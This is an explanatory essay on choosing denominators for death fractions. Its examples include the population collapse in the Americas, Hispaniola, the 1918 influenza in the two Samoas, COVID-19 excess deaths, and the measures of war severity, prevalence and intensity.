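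Koch and colleagues argue that the ice cores support a large population loss. Assuming that each person used about one hectare of land, they calculate that 55.8 million hectares returned to nature and absorbed enough carbon to lower atmospheric carbon dioxide by 3.5 parts per million, out of an observed fall of 7 to 10. A smaller loss would leave more of the fall unexplained. But estimates in the land-use reconstructions they review range from 0.18 to 6.25 hectares per person, and half as many people using twice as much land per person would have left the same area to regrow. The carbon record is therefore weak evidence for whether 40 or 60 million people lived in the Americas.

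### Raising the world total

To get the world fractions in the table, the denominator has to change along with the estimate for the Americas. The U.S. Census Bureau lists historical estimates of world population, among them 460 million for 1500 by the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben. According to Koch and colleagues, Biraben allowed about 40 or 41 million for the Americas, which leaves about 419 million people elsewhere. Write A for the population of the Americas before contact, S for the number left in 1600 and O for everyone outside the Americas. Then

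world fraction = (A − S) / (O + A)

Dobyns's implied loss of 106 million is 20% of a world population of 531 million. That total is Biraben's 460 million plus 71 million, because Biraben includes only 41 million people in the Americas and Dobyns's estimate is 71 million higher. Dividing by Biraben's unadjusted total would break the matching rule and give 23%. For the estimate of 60.5 million people in the Americas, the same correction lowers the fraction only from 11.8% to 11.4%.

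The claim that a tenth of humanity died comes from The World's popular article *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population*, which gives no figure for the world population. Fifty-six million is 10% of 560 million, but the estimates for 1500 in the U.S. Census Bureau's table range from 425 to 540 million. The demographer John Durand estimated 440 to 540 million, including about 41 million in the Americas. Replacing that 41 million with 60.5 million gives a world population of 460 to 560 million, and 54.5 million deaths would be 9.7% to 11.9% of that. "Around 10 percent" is a fair summary of the new estimate, though slightly low.

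World population estimates that assume few people in the Americas give a much lower death fraction. McEvedy and Jones, whose 1978 atlas is the source of the 425 million world total, put the loss in the Americas at 40%. The recalculation by Koch and colleagues implies that McEvedy and Jones started from about 14 million people there, so the loss would be under 6 million, or 1.3% of the world population.

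The World's article also calls the collapse the largest mortality event in history relative to world population. The median estimate exceeds the roughly 7% of world population that the Black Death killed in documented places, but the Pongratz and HYDE figures do not, and the upper estimates for the Black Death reach 14%. If everyone in the Americas counts as exposed, the median estimate implies that the collapse reached only 12.6% of humanity but killed 90% of them. The Black Death reached at least a fifth of humanity and killed a much smaller share of those people.

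### Hispaniola

The disagreement is widest for Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. The Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas, an eyewitness to the conquest, reported a population of 4 million. Modern scholars working from his report have reached figures from 60,000 to 8 million. The 60,000 estimate leaves out accounts from the time of deaths after the Spanish arrived. Critics of the 8 million estimate object to its assumed ratio of workers to population, its assumed path of decline between 1492 and 1496, and its use of a disputed tribute count.

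The island's first census, in 1508, counted 60,000 Indigenous people. The table shows how many had died or otherwise disappeared by then for different assumed starting populations. The world fractions use Biraben's world population estimate of 460 million.

| Hispaniola in 1492 | Loss by 1508 | Regional fraction | World fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 40% | 0.01% |
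| 400,000 | 340,000 | 85% | 0.07% |
| 4 million | 3.94 million | 98.5% | 0.9% |
| 8 million | 7.94 million | 99% | 1.7% |

Koch and colleagues report a loss of 85% for a starting population of 4 million. This looks like a mistake, because 85% fits a starting population of 400,000.

Ancient DNA provides evidence about population size that doesn't depend on Las Casas. In *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean*, Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues (2020) analysed genomes from 174 ancient people together with 89 published earlier. Two people who share a long identical stretch of DNA probably had a common ancestor within the past few centuries, because each generation breaks such stretches up. Random pairs share them more often in a small population. The researchers compared the X chromosomes of men from Hispaniola and Puerto Rico to estimate the *effective population size*, roughly the number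 of people in an idealised, randomly mating population that would show the same amount of sharing. Their estimate was 3,082, with a 95% confidence interval of 1,530 to 8,150.

The number of living people is typically about three times the effective population size and can be up to ten times as large. That gives between 4,600 and 81,500 people on the two islands together. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that estimates in the hundreds of thousands or millions are too large, but they say colonisation was indisputably devastating.

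The genetic estimate is hard to reconcile with the census of 1508. Its central range implies 9,000 to 31,000 people on both islands, fewer than the Spanish counted on Hispaniola alone after sixteen years of conquest. Even if all 81,500 people at the top of the full range had lived on Hispaniola, the island would have lost only about a quarter of them by 1508. Either the census was badly wrong or the DNA understates the population in 1492. An understatement is quite possible, because the estimate reflects about twenty generations, and a population that grew quickly in its last century or two would have been larger than its DNA suggests. Such growth could perhaps reconcile the DNA with a population of one or two hundred thousand. But four million people would be almost 500 times the top of the range for effective size, and I don't see how late growth could account for that.

 

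Hispaniola's population hardly affects the total for the hemisphere. Most scholars put the whole Caribbean at 300,000 to 500,000 people, less than 1% of the hemisphere total of 60.5 million.

### One event or many

The median estimate covers 108 years, from 1492 to 1600, and many separate epidemics. A list of catastrophes limited to events lasting thirty years or less would omit the collapse or split it into separate epidemics. Estimates for central Mexico suggest how large those epidemics might have been. Koch and colleagues cite estimates that smallpox killed 30% to 50% of Mexico's Indigenous people in 1520, and that an epidemic known as *cocoliztli*, whose cause scholars still dispute, killed 80% between 1545 and 1548.

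If central Mexico began with 20 million people and smallpox killed 30% of them, 6 million died and 14 million were left. If *cocoliztli* then killed 80% of the survivors, another 11.2 million died, which left 2.8 million. The census of 1568 implies a population of about 2.7 million, so the two epidemics could account for nearly the whole decline. In a world of about 480 million people, they would have killed 1.3% and 2.3% of the population. Together they would have killed 3.6% within a thirty-year window, less than a third of the 11.4% for the whole hemisphere over the full century. These death tolls and world shares would be smaller if central Mexico began with fewer than 20 million people.

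The long window also makes the usual comparison with the Black Death uneven. The standard Black Death toll covers about seven years and excludes the plagues that kept returning to Europe for centuries, while the toll for the Americas includes every epidemic up to 1600. Spread evenly over 108 years, 11.4% is about 0.1% of the world's population a year, against about 1% a year for the Black Death. World population rose from 460 to 579 million during the sixteenth century on Biraben's figures. In the Americas, a 90% loss over the same 108 years is an average decline of about 2% a year.

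Koch and colleagues think that epidemics of the 1600s and 1700s caused most of the depopulation in what are now the United States and Canada. A hemisphere-wide loss "by 1600" would therefore include a large region where most of the decline had not yet happened.

### War, forced labour and hunger

The abstract of the 2019 paper attributes the 90% loss to epidemics, but its main text describes a loss from repeated epidemics together with war, slavery and famine. The Italian demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci has long objected to treating disease as the whole explanation. *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (Livi-Bacci, 2006) points out that the conquerors, administrators and missionaries who saw the collapse mentioned disease but also blamed forced labour, overwork, war and social dislocation. *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe* (Livi Bacci, 2003) warns that the emphasis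 on epidemics can seriously distort the history.

Livi-Bacci's doubts about smallpox rest partly on arithmetic. Survivors are immune, so a later outbreak can kill only people born since the last one. He found that smallpox alone could cut a population by 60% in a fairly short time, but only in an extreme case. Three epidemics would have to strike in succession with no population recovery in between, each infecting everyone who was not immune and killing 40% of them. If survivors gained no immunity, the same three epidemics would kill 78%, since 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 leaves 22% alive.

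Koch and colleagues argue that the Americas faced many diseases, and that surviving smallpox gave no protection against measles or influenza. They count at least eight major diseases and assume that each killed 30% of the people alive when it arrived. Eight such losses in a row would leave 0.7⁸, or about 6%, of the population, a loss of 94%. This calculation assumes that every disease spread across the whole hemisphere and that births never replaced any of the losses. Coastal Peru lost only about 10% of its population at first, which suggests local waves rather than epidemics that reached everyone. Allowing for births changes the result only slightly. If the population had grown by 0.5% a year between epidemics for a century, the 6% left would have become about 9.5%, still a loss of around 90%.

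Several diseases together could have caused a loss of 90%, though smallpox alone almost certainly could not. That doesn't show that disease caused all of it. The causes also made one another worse, since people died of fevers when nobody was well enough to feed them, and harvests failed when farmers were sick or had been taken away to work. No one has a reliable way to divide the 54.5 million deaths among causes. The 90% is best read as the fraction killed by conquest and epidemics together, so it is an upper limit on the fraction killed by disease.

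### Smaller peoples

Some smaller populations are easier to measure. Iceland's 1703 census counted about 50,000 people. Smallpox struck in 1707, and Koch and colleagues cite an estimate that it had killed 20% to 25% of Icelanders by 1709. That is 10,000 to 12,500 people, or about 0.002% of the world's population at the time.

Measles reached Fiji in 1875, soon after Britain annexed the islands, when a British warship brought the chief Cakobau and his party home from Sydney. The commonly quoted toll is about 40,000 deaths in a population of about 150,000, both rough estimates. That is about 27% of Fijians, a larger share than influenza killed in Samoa in 1918, and about 0.003% of the world's population.

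The Mandan were a farming people who lived in villages on the upper Missouri, in present-day North Dakota. Smallpox reached them by steamboat in the summer of 1837. Historians usually put the Mandan at 1,600 to 2,000 people before the epidemic and fewer than 150 after it, a loss of more than 90%. The starting figure could be wrong by several hundred people without changing that fraction much. The epidemic killed fewer than 2,000 Mandan, which was less than 0.0002% of a world population of more than a billion.

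## Who counts as exposed, and who decides where the region ends?

The Mandan lived in a few villages and smallpox reached all of them, so their regional and exposed populations were the same. For most events, the choice of denominator is less clear. Influenza in 1918 reached almost every inhabited place, yet it killed about 0.2% of Danes and about a fifth of the people of Western Samoa. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 0.2% of the local population if the region is Manhattan, and about 0.02% if it is New York State.

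### Four meanings of "exposed"

The exposed population can mean everyone living where the hazard arrived, everyone susceptible to it, everyone who came into contact with it, or everyone it infected or injured. The choice matters a lot for the invented plague that killed 30 million people. It reached communities of 60 million people and infected 40 million of them. Suppose also that 6 million of them were immune and that 48 million came into contact with an infected flea or a sick person.

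| Meaning of "exposed" | People | Reach (r) | Fraction killed within reach (q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living where the plague arrived | 60 million | 15% | 50% |
| Susceptible | 54 million | 13.5% | 55.6% |
| In contact with it | 48 million | 12% | 62.5% |
| Infected | 40 million | 10% | 75% |

In every row, reach multiplied by the fraction killed equals 7.5% of the world's population. But one historian could report that a plague killed 50% and another that the same plague killed 75%, and readers need to know who is in each denominator to compare the two figures.

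The definition of exposed as "the people the hazard could have killed" is closest to the second row. Historians nearly always have to use the first row, because they know roughly how many people lived in a place but almost never how many were immune. Counting only susceptible people can also be circular. If survival is the only evidence of immunity, a strict enough definition leaves only the dead in the denominator, and q is 100% for every event.

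The infected are easier to count in a modern outbreak, but dividing by them gives case fatality, which can differ greatly from the other fractions. *Coupling between death spikes and birth troughs* covers Hong Kong's 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. About 300 people died, which is 0.0045% of the city's 6.7 million residents but 17% of the 1,730 people who fell ill. The two fractions differ by a factor of nearly 4,000. The city closed schools for a month and emptied a housing complex where 329 people had caught the disease, so most residents were probably never exposed to the virus. Nobody counted the people who were exposed, so their death fraction is known only to lie between 0.0045% and 17%.

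### Influenza in 1918

The 1918 influenza reached nearly everyone. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) identifies only one area of the South Pacific with no reported arrival by 1922, the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji. If the virus missed so little of even that ocean, close to 100% of humanity lived where it arrived, and the fraction of the world population killed is nearly the same as the fraction killed among people living where the virus arrived.

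The death toll is much less certain than the pandemic's reach. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* traces how estimates rose from 21.5 million in the 1920s to 24.7–39.3 million in 1991, and then to about 50 million in 2002, with an upper limit of 100 million. Because that limit is twice the central estimate, it is better read as an allowance for missing records than as a counted total. In 2018 Peter Spreeuwenberg and colleagues lowered the estimate to 17.4 million.

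Estimates of how many people caught the virus also differ. *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships* repeats the common figure of one third of the world, while the review of pandemic history gives over half. The table uses a world population of 1.85 billion, the number implied by the familiar death fraction of 2.7% for 50 million deaths.

| Deaths | Share of the world | Share of the infected, if half caught it | Share of the infected, if a third caught it |
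| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17.4 million | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 21.5 million | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 50 million | 2.7% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 million | 5.4% | 10.8% | 16.2% |

Dividing by the number of people infected instead of everyone alive doubles or triples the fraction, but using the highest death toll estimate instead of the lowest multiplies it by almost six. For an event that reaches the whole world, disagreement about the death toll therefore matters more than the choice of denominator.

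*The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo* cites a roughly 40-fold difference in death fractions between countries. Denmark lost about 0.2% of its people, Kenya 4.0% to 5.8%, and one Indian province up to 8%. Montevideo lost 0.11% in 1918 and 0.16% in 1919. Some of this difference comes from the methods, because the Montevideo study counted only respiratory deaths and the studies of Kenya and India used other methods.

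Japan's death records give 257,000 to 481,000 influenza deaths, or 0.47% to 0.88% of the population, which would be unusually low for Asia. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, distrusted those records and instead used population counts for each prefecture to estimate a loss of about 2 million people, or 3.62% to 3.71%. Some of that loss may be babies who were never born, since births dipped about nine months after the death peak wherever the pandemic hit hard. Replacing the death-record figure with Chandra's multiplies Japan's fraction by at least four but adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the world's.

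### The two Samoas

In 1918 New Zealand ran Western Samoa and the United States ran American Samoa, the smaller eastern part of the same island chain. Influenza spread quickly through Western Samoa and killed 19% to 22% of the population, the highest death rate recorded for any country or territory in the pandemic. Food shortages and a lack of medical help contributed to the toll.

From 23 November 1918, American Samoa kept arriving passengers and crews under observation for five days before they could land. McLeod and colleagues found that the quarantine apparently kept the pandemic out. Influenza arrived in 1920, but officials recorded no deaths from it in a population of about 8,000. The small administration could have missed a few deaths, but it could hardly have missed the 1,500 or more that Western Samoa's death rate would have produced.

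Whether the American Samoans count as exposed depends on the period covered. They were presumably as susceptible as their neighbours, but the hazard had not reached them in 1918 or 1919, and by 1920 it had. Extending the count from 1919 to 1920 therefore adds 8,000 people with no recorded deaths to the denominator. Combining them with Western Samoa's population of about 38,000 gives a loss of 16% to 18% for the two territories together.

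If "exposed" covers only the places the virus reached, a successful quarantine reduces the number of people exposed but does not change the fraction of them who die. Someone who compared only exposed fractions would conclude that American Samoa's quarantine had achieved nothing. Death fractions for the region or the world do reflect the lives it saved.

The contrast between the Samoas is the most striking one available, and it probably overstates what quarantine usually did. *Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from 1918, concludes that most maritime quarantines failed because they began too late or let in people who had no symptoms yet. In the Pacific, Fiji and Tahiti released passengers who looked healthy, and they lost 5.2% and 19% of their populations. Four places held everyone, and the virus came late to all of them:

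| Place | When influenza arrived | Death fraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainland Australia | January 1919 | 0.24% |
| Tasmania | August 1919 | 0.08% |
| American Samoa | 1920 | none recorded |
| New Caledonia | July 1921 | under 1% |

Tasmania's chief health officer thought the infection was milder there than on the mainland. The virus may have weakened over time, though McLeod and colleagues say there is little good data to support this. If it did, the American Samoans of 1920 were exposed to a weaker virus than the one that struck Western Samoa, and "exposed to the 1918 influenza" does not mean the same thing for both populations.

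Fiji's 5.2% has a boundary problem of its own. Its denominator includes the Lau and Yasawa islanders, whom the virus never reached, so the loss among Fijians in its path was somewhat higher. (Measles had killed a much larger share of Fijians in 1875.)

### Where the region ends

Foreign governments drew the line between the Samoas in 1899, and it happened to matter in 1918 because the two administrations behaved differently. Most boundaries have less to do with the hazard. *Coupling between death spikes and birth troughs* divides about 3,000 deaths on 11 September 2001 by the 8 million residents of New York City. A note beside the result calls the definition of the area "somewhat arbitrary" and offers Manhattan and New York State as alternatives. With populations from the 2000 census, the three choices give:

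| Area | Population | Death fraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan | 1.5 million | 0.2% |
| New York City | 8 million | 0.037% |
| New York State | 19 million | 0.016% |

The study was looking for a dip in births nine months after the attacks, so it had good reason to use New York City, which publishes monthly births and deaths. Many regional denominators are chosen this way, with the boundary following whichever office kept the statistics. Manhattan would have been a poor choice under the matching rule, because many of the dead commuted from elsewhere. About 400 of the dead were firefighters and police officers, many of whom were in danger only because they had come to help.

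For the 1923 earthquake in Japan's Kanto region, the study gives death fractions of 0.11% for Japan, 0.8% for Tokyo and 1.3% for Yokohama. Its toll of 62,000 comes from comparing deaths in 1923 with those in the years on either side, and is well below the usual 105,000 to 143,000. Using the higher tolls would roughly double Japan's fraction, to between 0.19% and 0.25%, while narrowing the region from Japan to Yokohama raises the fraction about twelvefold.

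A ratio calculated for an area can change when someone redraws the boundaries, even though nothing on the ground has changed. Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*. Suppose an island has four districts, one in each quarter, with 1,000 people in each. A flood kills 600 people in the northwest, 400 in the northeast and nobody in the south. The death fraction is 60% for the northwest district, 50% for the northern half and 25% for the whole island.

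| How the map divides the island | Death fractions |
| --- | --- |
| Four districts | 60%, 40%, 0%, 0% |
| North and south | 50%, 0% |
| West and east | 30%, 20% |
| Whole island | 25% |

Larger areas combine badly hit places with untouched ones, so the highest fraction falls from 60% for a district to 25% for the island. Geographers call this the *scale effect*. Areas of the same size can also give different fractions depending on where their boundaries run, which is the *zoning effect*. The flood looks like a disaster in one half of the island if the line separates north from south, but moderately bad everywhere if it separates west from east. Only the population-weighted average stays the same, at 25% in every row.

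### Drawing the region around the dead

The problem gets worse if someone draws the region after the event, around the places that suffered most. On the island, a historian writing about "the flooded north" gets 50% and one writing about "the northwest disaster zone" gets 60%. Each chose an area because of its deaths and then divided those deaths by its population, so the fraction was bound to be high.

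Drawing a region around the worst-hit places can produce a high death fraction by chance alone. Imagine 100 towns of equal size that face the same risk. By chance, an epidemic kills 28% of the people in ten of them and 8% in the other ninety, or 10% overall. A region made up of the ten worst-hit towns would have lost 28%, and a reader would naturally look for something special about those towns.

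Picking the worst case from a list of existing areas is a milder version of the same error. Western Samoa's 19% to 22% is the highest of many national figures, so it is a poor guide to what a typical country should have expected. But its border existed before the virus arrived, which limits how extreme the figure can get, whereas someone free to draw the border can shrink the area to a single household in which everybody died.

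The simplest way to avoid fitting the region to the deaths is to use a boundary that predates the event. A boundary drawn afterward also works if it is based on evidence about the hazard, without looking at the deaths. It could include, for example, every district where the ground shook above a certain strength, or every island where a ship landed with influenza aboard.

Working out who was exposed is much harder for old epidemics, because deaths are often the only evidence that the disease arrived. A medieval village that caught plague and lost few people looks just like one that plague missed. If historians leave both out, the fraction killed among "affected populations" will be too high, and nobody can tell by how much.

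### Exposure fixed in advance

Insurers have to choose a denominator before the deaths occur. In *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing*, Leppisaari (2013) wanted to estimate how often a single accident might kill large numbers of Finns. Finland's records had too few big accidents to fit the extreme end of the distribution, so he added accidents from Sweden, which has a similar geography and economy. The combined list had 139 accidents between 1910 and 2009 that each killed at least four people.

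The sinking of the ferry *Estonia* in 1994 killed 552 Swedes and 10 Finns, and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed 543 Swedes and 179 Finns. Leppisaari used the Swedish toll for both, reasoning that accidents of either type and size could have happened to Finns. He left the ferry's toll at 552 but scaled the tsunami's down to 316, by the ratio of the two populations, because a smaller country sends fewer tourists abroad.

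Exposure means different things for a ferry sinking and a tsunami. A sinking ferry can kill only the people aboard, and the number of berths doesn't depend on the size of the country they come from. A tsunami can kill only people near the shore, and Leppisaari used national population as a proxy for how many of them would be Finnish tourists.

The stand-in was rough, since 316 is 77% more than the number of Finns who died. Perhaps a smaller share of Finns were on holiday there, or perhaps they were staying on beaches that were hit less hard, and we can't tell which from one wave. But the error is small compared with the other uncertainties. The model estimates that the accident Finland should expect once in a century would kill 170 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 to 1,100.

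We can define exposure before a disaster, but only as a probability. The day before the tsunami, every Finn had some small chance of being on an Indian Ocean beach the next morning, so the whole population was a reasonable denominator. The day after, the exposed were the particular people who had been on particular beaches, and a far higher fraction of them had died. The advantage of the earlier denominator is that nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result.

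### COVID-19

WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) gives the latest official world estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, or about 0.28% of the 7.8 billion people alive when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Countries reported only 7.0 million deaths from the disease, or 0.09%. The excess includes people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed as well as those the virus killed. Other estimates are higher. The model by *The Economist* that Our World in Data uses had reached 27 million by November 2023, or about 0.35%.

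WHO's published estimates for individual countries are older and stop at the end of 2021 (*Global excess deaths associated with COVID-19 (modelled estimates)*, 2021, last updated in May 2023). *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, comparing weekly deaths in 34 mostly rich countries with the trend from 2015 to 2019. To match the study's first period, the world figure below leaves out the 3.3 million excess deaths that WHO estimates for 2023.

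| Population | Excess deaths, 2020–2022, as a share of population |
| --- | --- |
| World | 0.24% |
| Bulgaria | 1.07% |
| Lithuania | 0.81% |
| United States | 0.41% |
| New Zealand | −0.02% |

New Zealand's fraction is negative because fewer people died than the earlier trend predicted, whereas a fraction based on counted deaths from the virus cannot be negative.

Bulgaria's fraction is more than four times the world's and the highest of the 34 countries in one study, but that study mostly leaves out poorer countries with worse records. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* gives Peru 946 excess deaths per 100,000 by December 2022, or about 0.95%. The figures for Peru and Bulgaria come from different sources and are too close to rank the two countries with confidence.

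Nearly everyone in Bulgaria lived where the virus arrived, but their susceptibility varied widely. Chen and colleagues estimate excess deaths from 2020 to 2024 at 1.13% of the whole population. The share was roughly zero for children under 15, 0.24% for people aged 15 to 64, 2.4% for ages 65 to 74, 5.5% for ages 75 to 84, and 14.4% for ages 85 and over. Anyone who defines the exposed as the susceptible has to choose an age at which susceptibility begins, and that choice can put the fraction almost anywhere between 1% and 14%.

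Age differences also distort comparisons between countries, as they did between Florida and Alaska, and *Covid-19 related excess mortality* adjusts for them in the same way. Peru's population is much younger than Bulgaria's, so if the two countries lost about the same share of their people, a Peruvian was probably in more danger than a Bulgarian of the same age.

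## Why do some researchers divide war deaths by the population of the countries fighting?

Dividing war deaths by the population of the countries fighting shows how deadly the war was for those societies, while dividing by world population shows what share of humanity it killed. Wars can rank differently on the two measures. The Second World War killed more than fifty times as many soldiers as the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, in which Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, but it killed a smaller share of the combined population of the countries involved.

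### Severity, prevalence and intensity

Researchers who compare wars usually count *battle deaths*, roughly the soldiers who died in the fighting, because consistent totals that include civilians rarely exist. *Is War Declining?* (Mogensen, 2021), a philosopher's notes on the debate, describes three ways to use these counts. *Severity* is the number of battle deaths. *Prevalence* is battle deaths divided by world population. *Intensity* is battle deaths divided by the combined pre-war population of the states fighting, called the *belligerent population*.

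Prevalence equals intensity multiplied by the share of the world's people who live in the warring states. This product is r × q, with everyone in those states counted as exposed.

The table applies all three measures to four wars. The death tolls come from the interstate war list in Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816–2007*, which most of this literature uses. The populations are rounded estimates, and the belligerent totals cover the home territory of each state that the project lists as a participant, without its colonies. The percentages are calculated from these figures.

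| War | Battle deaths (severity) | World population | Belligerent population | Prevalence | Intensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraguayan War | 0.31 million | 1.3 billion | 11 million | 0.024% | 2.8% |
| First World War | 8.6 million | 1.8 billion | 620 million | 0.48% | 1.4% |
| Second World War | 16.6 million | 2.25 billion | 1.3 billion | 0.74% | 1.3% |
| Korean War | 0.91 million | 2.5 billion | 960 million | 0.036% | 0.09% |

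The Paraguayan War ranks last by severity and prevalence but first by intensity. The countries that fought it had under 1% of the world's people, so even a very deadly war among them could kill only a small fraction of the world's population. The countries that fought the Second World War had about 58%. The two world wars are too close in intensity to rank.

The Paraguayan figure is the least certain. Correlates of War puts Paraguay's battle deaths at 200,000. If the country had about 450,000 people, by one common estimate, 200,000 deaths would be nearly every man and boy, so the toll probably includes many deaths from disease and hunger. Halving Paraguay's toll lowers the war's intensity to 1.9%, which is still higher than in either world war.

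The Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88 is a less certain case. Mogensen reports that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), ranks it above the Second World War by intensity, along with the Paraguayan War and the Chaco War of the 1930s between Bolivia and Paraguay. Correlates of War gives 1.25 million battle deaths for Iran and Iraq, about 2.4% of their 52 million people. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel write in *After the Hemoclysm* that this toll is at least twice too high. Halving it gives 1.2%, slightly below the Second World War.

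"Intensity" has also had other meanings. An early Correlates of War study used it for battle deaths per nation-month of fighting, and the political scientist Jack Levy used it for great-power battle deaths per million people in Europe. Goldstein, in *Data Analysis 3*, reprints Levy's list of 119 wars from 1495 to 1975, which gives 57,616 deaths per million Europeans (5.8%) for the First World War, 93,665 (9.4%) for the Second and 6,821 (0.7%) for Korea.

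Levy's rates for the twentieth century look far too high. His death tolls and rates imply a European population of only 134 to 140 million, but Europe had more than 450 million people in 1914. Europe's population is also a poor denominator for the Korean War, because dividing the deaths of Chinese and American soldiers by the number of Europeans breaks the matching rule. It makes more sense for the earlier centuries on his list, when most great-power wars were European. Goldstein thought Levy's rate might measure a war's impact on society better than a raw count of deaths, but he found that the two gave largely similar results and mostly reported the count.

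Some researchers use no denominator. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) compares 95 wars between states by absolute battle deaths, which suits a study of how conflicts grow large.

### The case for world population

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that most kinds of violence have declined over the long run. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he defends using rates by asking what chance a person alive in a given era had of becoming a victim. He adds that counting victims without regard to population leads to absurd conclusions, such as that halving a population while leaving its murder rate unchanged would be better than cutting the rate by a third.

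Those are reasons to divide by some population, but not necessarily the world's. When Pinker follows one country over time, he divides by that country's population. He uses the world's population to compare distant times and places, partly because population estimates for small areas in the distant past are unreliable. He also thinks that a free choice among city, country and continent leaves "too much latitude to push the numbers around", which is the same worry as drawing a region around the dead. Dividing by the population of the countries fighting reduces this problem, since national borders usually exist before a war starts, but researchers still have to decide which countries were fighting.

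Critics have objected to any rate. The psychologist Robert Epstein, reviewing Pinker's book, complained that by its logic two million war deaths a year would be acceptable in a world of nine billion. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, replied that only an innumerate person could write this. Turchin is right that a person's risk depends on the rate, but a lower rate doesn't make the deaths matter less. In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) divide by world population but say that a war killing a million people is a disaster whether the world has five billion people or nine.

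Their paper shows how much the denominator can affect the conclusion. The physicist and computer scientist Aaron Clauset had used absolute battle deaths to compare the sizes of wars between states before and after 1945, and could not reject the hypothesis that nothing had changed. Spagat and van Weezel divided each war's deaths by the world population when it began, and included civil wars. By their figures, the First World War killed 499 people per 100,000 and the Second 781, slightly more than in the table above.

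They then asked how likely the quiet decades after 1945 would have been if nothing had changed. One of the 362 wars up to 1945 reached the size of the Second World War. If each later war had the same 1-in-362 chance, the probability that none of the next 212 would reach it is (361/362)²¹², or 0.56, so the absence of another such war is weak evidence of change. Counting all three wars that killed at least 52 per 100,000, the third being the American Civil War, lowers the probability to 0.17, which suggests a decline but is still above the usual 0.05 threshold. Moving the dividing line to 1950 put two of the largest wars, the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War, in the earlier group, and many of the tests then fell below the threshold. They say that adjusting for world population was essential to these results. The results also depend on the 1950 dividing line, which they considered after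 others had proposed 1945.

### The case for belligerent population

Braumoeller accepts that world population is the right denominator for treating war as a worldwide public health problem, but he wants to understand "the nature of war as a form of organized human behavior". Suppose two countries with 10 million people between them fight a war that kills 100,000 soldiers. Its intensity is 1%. Its prevalence is 0.01% if the world has a billion people and about 0.001% if it has eight billion, although the fighting is identical. Someone studying how far governments will go once they are at war would not want that difference in the data.

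Intensity, or war deaths divided by the population of the countries fighting, is closer to what a citizen of one of those countries might want to know, the chance of dying in the war. Williams, in *Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that this measure treats death in war as a political risk that begins only when countries choose to fight, whereas dividing by world population puts it in the same category as heart disease. Braumoeller, however, uses both measures to forecast how large future wars might be.

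Braumoeller suspects that prevalence falls for reasons unrelated to peace. "Almost any state-level phenomenon, divided by population, is going to decrease over time," he told Kordunsky (2013), in *Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations are Less Warlike*. Armies have grown more slowly than populations, so the share of people who die in battle could fall even if soldiers faced the same danger as before. Mogensen reports that Braumoeller found no significant change in severity over the past two centuries and no trend in intensity from 1816 to 2007. Some of his tests only just detected a decline in prevalence after the Second World War.

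The objection about population growth applies to intensity as well, because the countries at war have also grown. The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt found that larger societies lose more people to war but a smaller share of their population. Bower (2017) reports in *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* that their data covered 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human societies without states, the countries in both world wars and 97 other wars between states. Falk attributes the pattern to "safety in numbers" rather than to larger societies being less inclined to violence. If that is right, a ranking by intensity will tend to place wars between small countries higher, and Paraguay's two wars would rank near the top partly because Paraguay and most of its opponents were small.

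Pinker replies that population size can't explain why death rates differ between countries in the same war. In the Second World War the Soviet Union lost nearly 1% of its population a year and India almost none, mainly because India was thousands of miles from the main fighting. He is probably right about India. But his example also shows a weakness in dividing by the population of the countries fighting, which counts everyone in them as exposed, however far they are from the war.

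### Allies who barely fight

Correlates of War records 7.5 million Soviet battle deaths in the Second World War, about 4.4% of a population of 170 million. India had about 380 million people, and its army lost around 87,000 men, or 0.02% of the population. Pooling the two countries gives an intensity of 1.4%, far below the Soviet figure and far above the Indian one.

The table above omits India only because it was a British colony and the project lists states. Its viceroy declared war in 1939, so there is a good case for including it. Adding India's people and its dead lowers the intensity of the Second World War from 1.3% to about 1.0%. Including India would also lower the figure for the First World War, in which it fought too. China is in the table, with over 500 million people and battle deaths of about 0.3% of its population. Without China, the intensity of the Second World War rises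 to about 2%, well above that of the First.

The Korean War shows the problem more clearly. North and South Korea lost 430,000 of their roughly 30 million people in battle, or 1.4%, about the same share as the belligerents of the First World War. The war's intensity is only 0.09%, because the denominator also includes 550 million Chinese, 150 million Americans and the people of a dozen countries that sent small contingents. Colombia's 12 million people are counted because it sent a battalion, which lost about 140 men.

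A war's intensity therefore depends a good deal on which countries count as participants. In the version of the Correlates of War data that pairs opposing countries, a state counts if it suffered 100 battle-related deaths or deployed 1,000 troops. Political scientists also disagree about particular countries. *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (Reiter 2020), a review of Braumoeller's book, describes a rival dataset that adds the Soviet Union and New Zealand to the participants in the Korean War. Including their 180 million people would lower the war's intensity from 0.09% to 0.08%.

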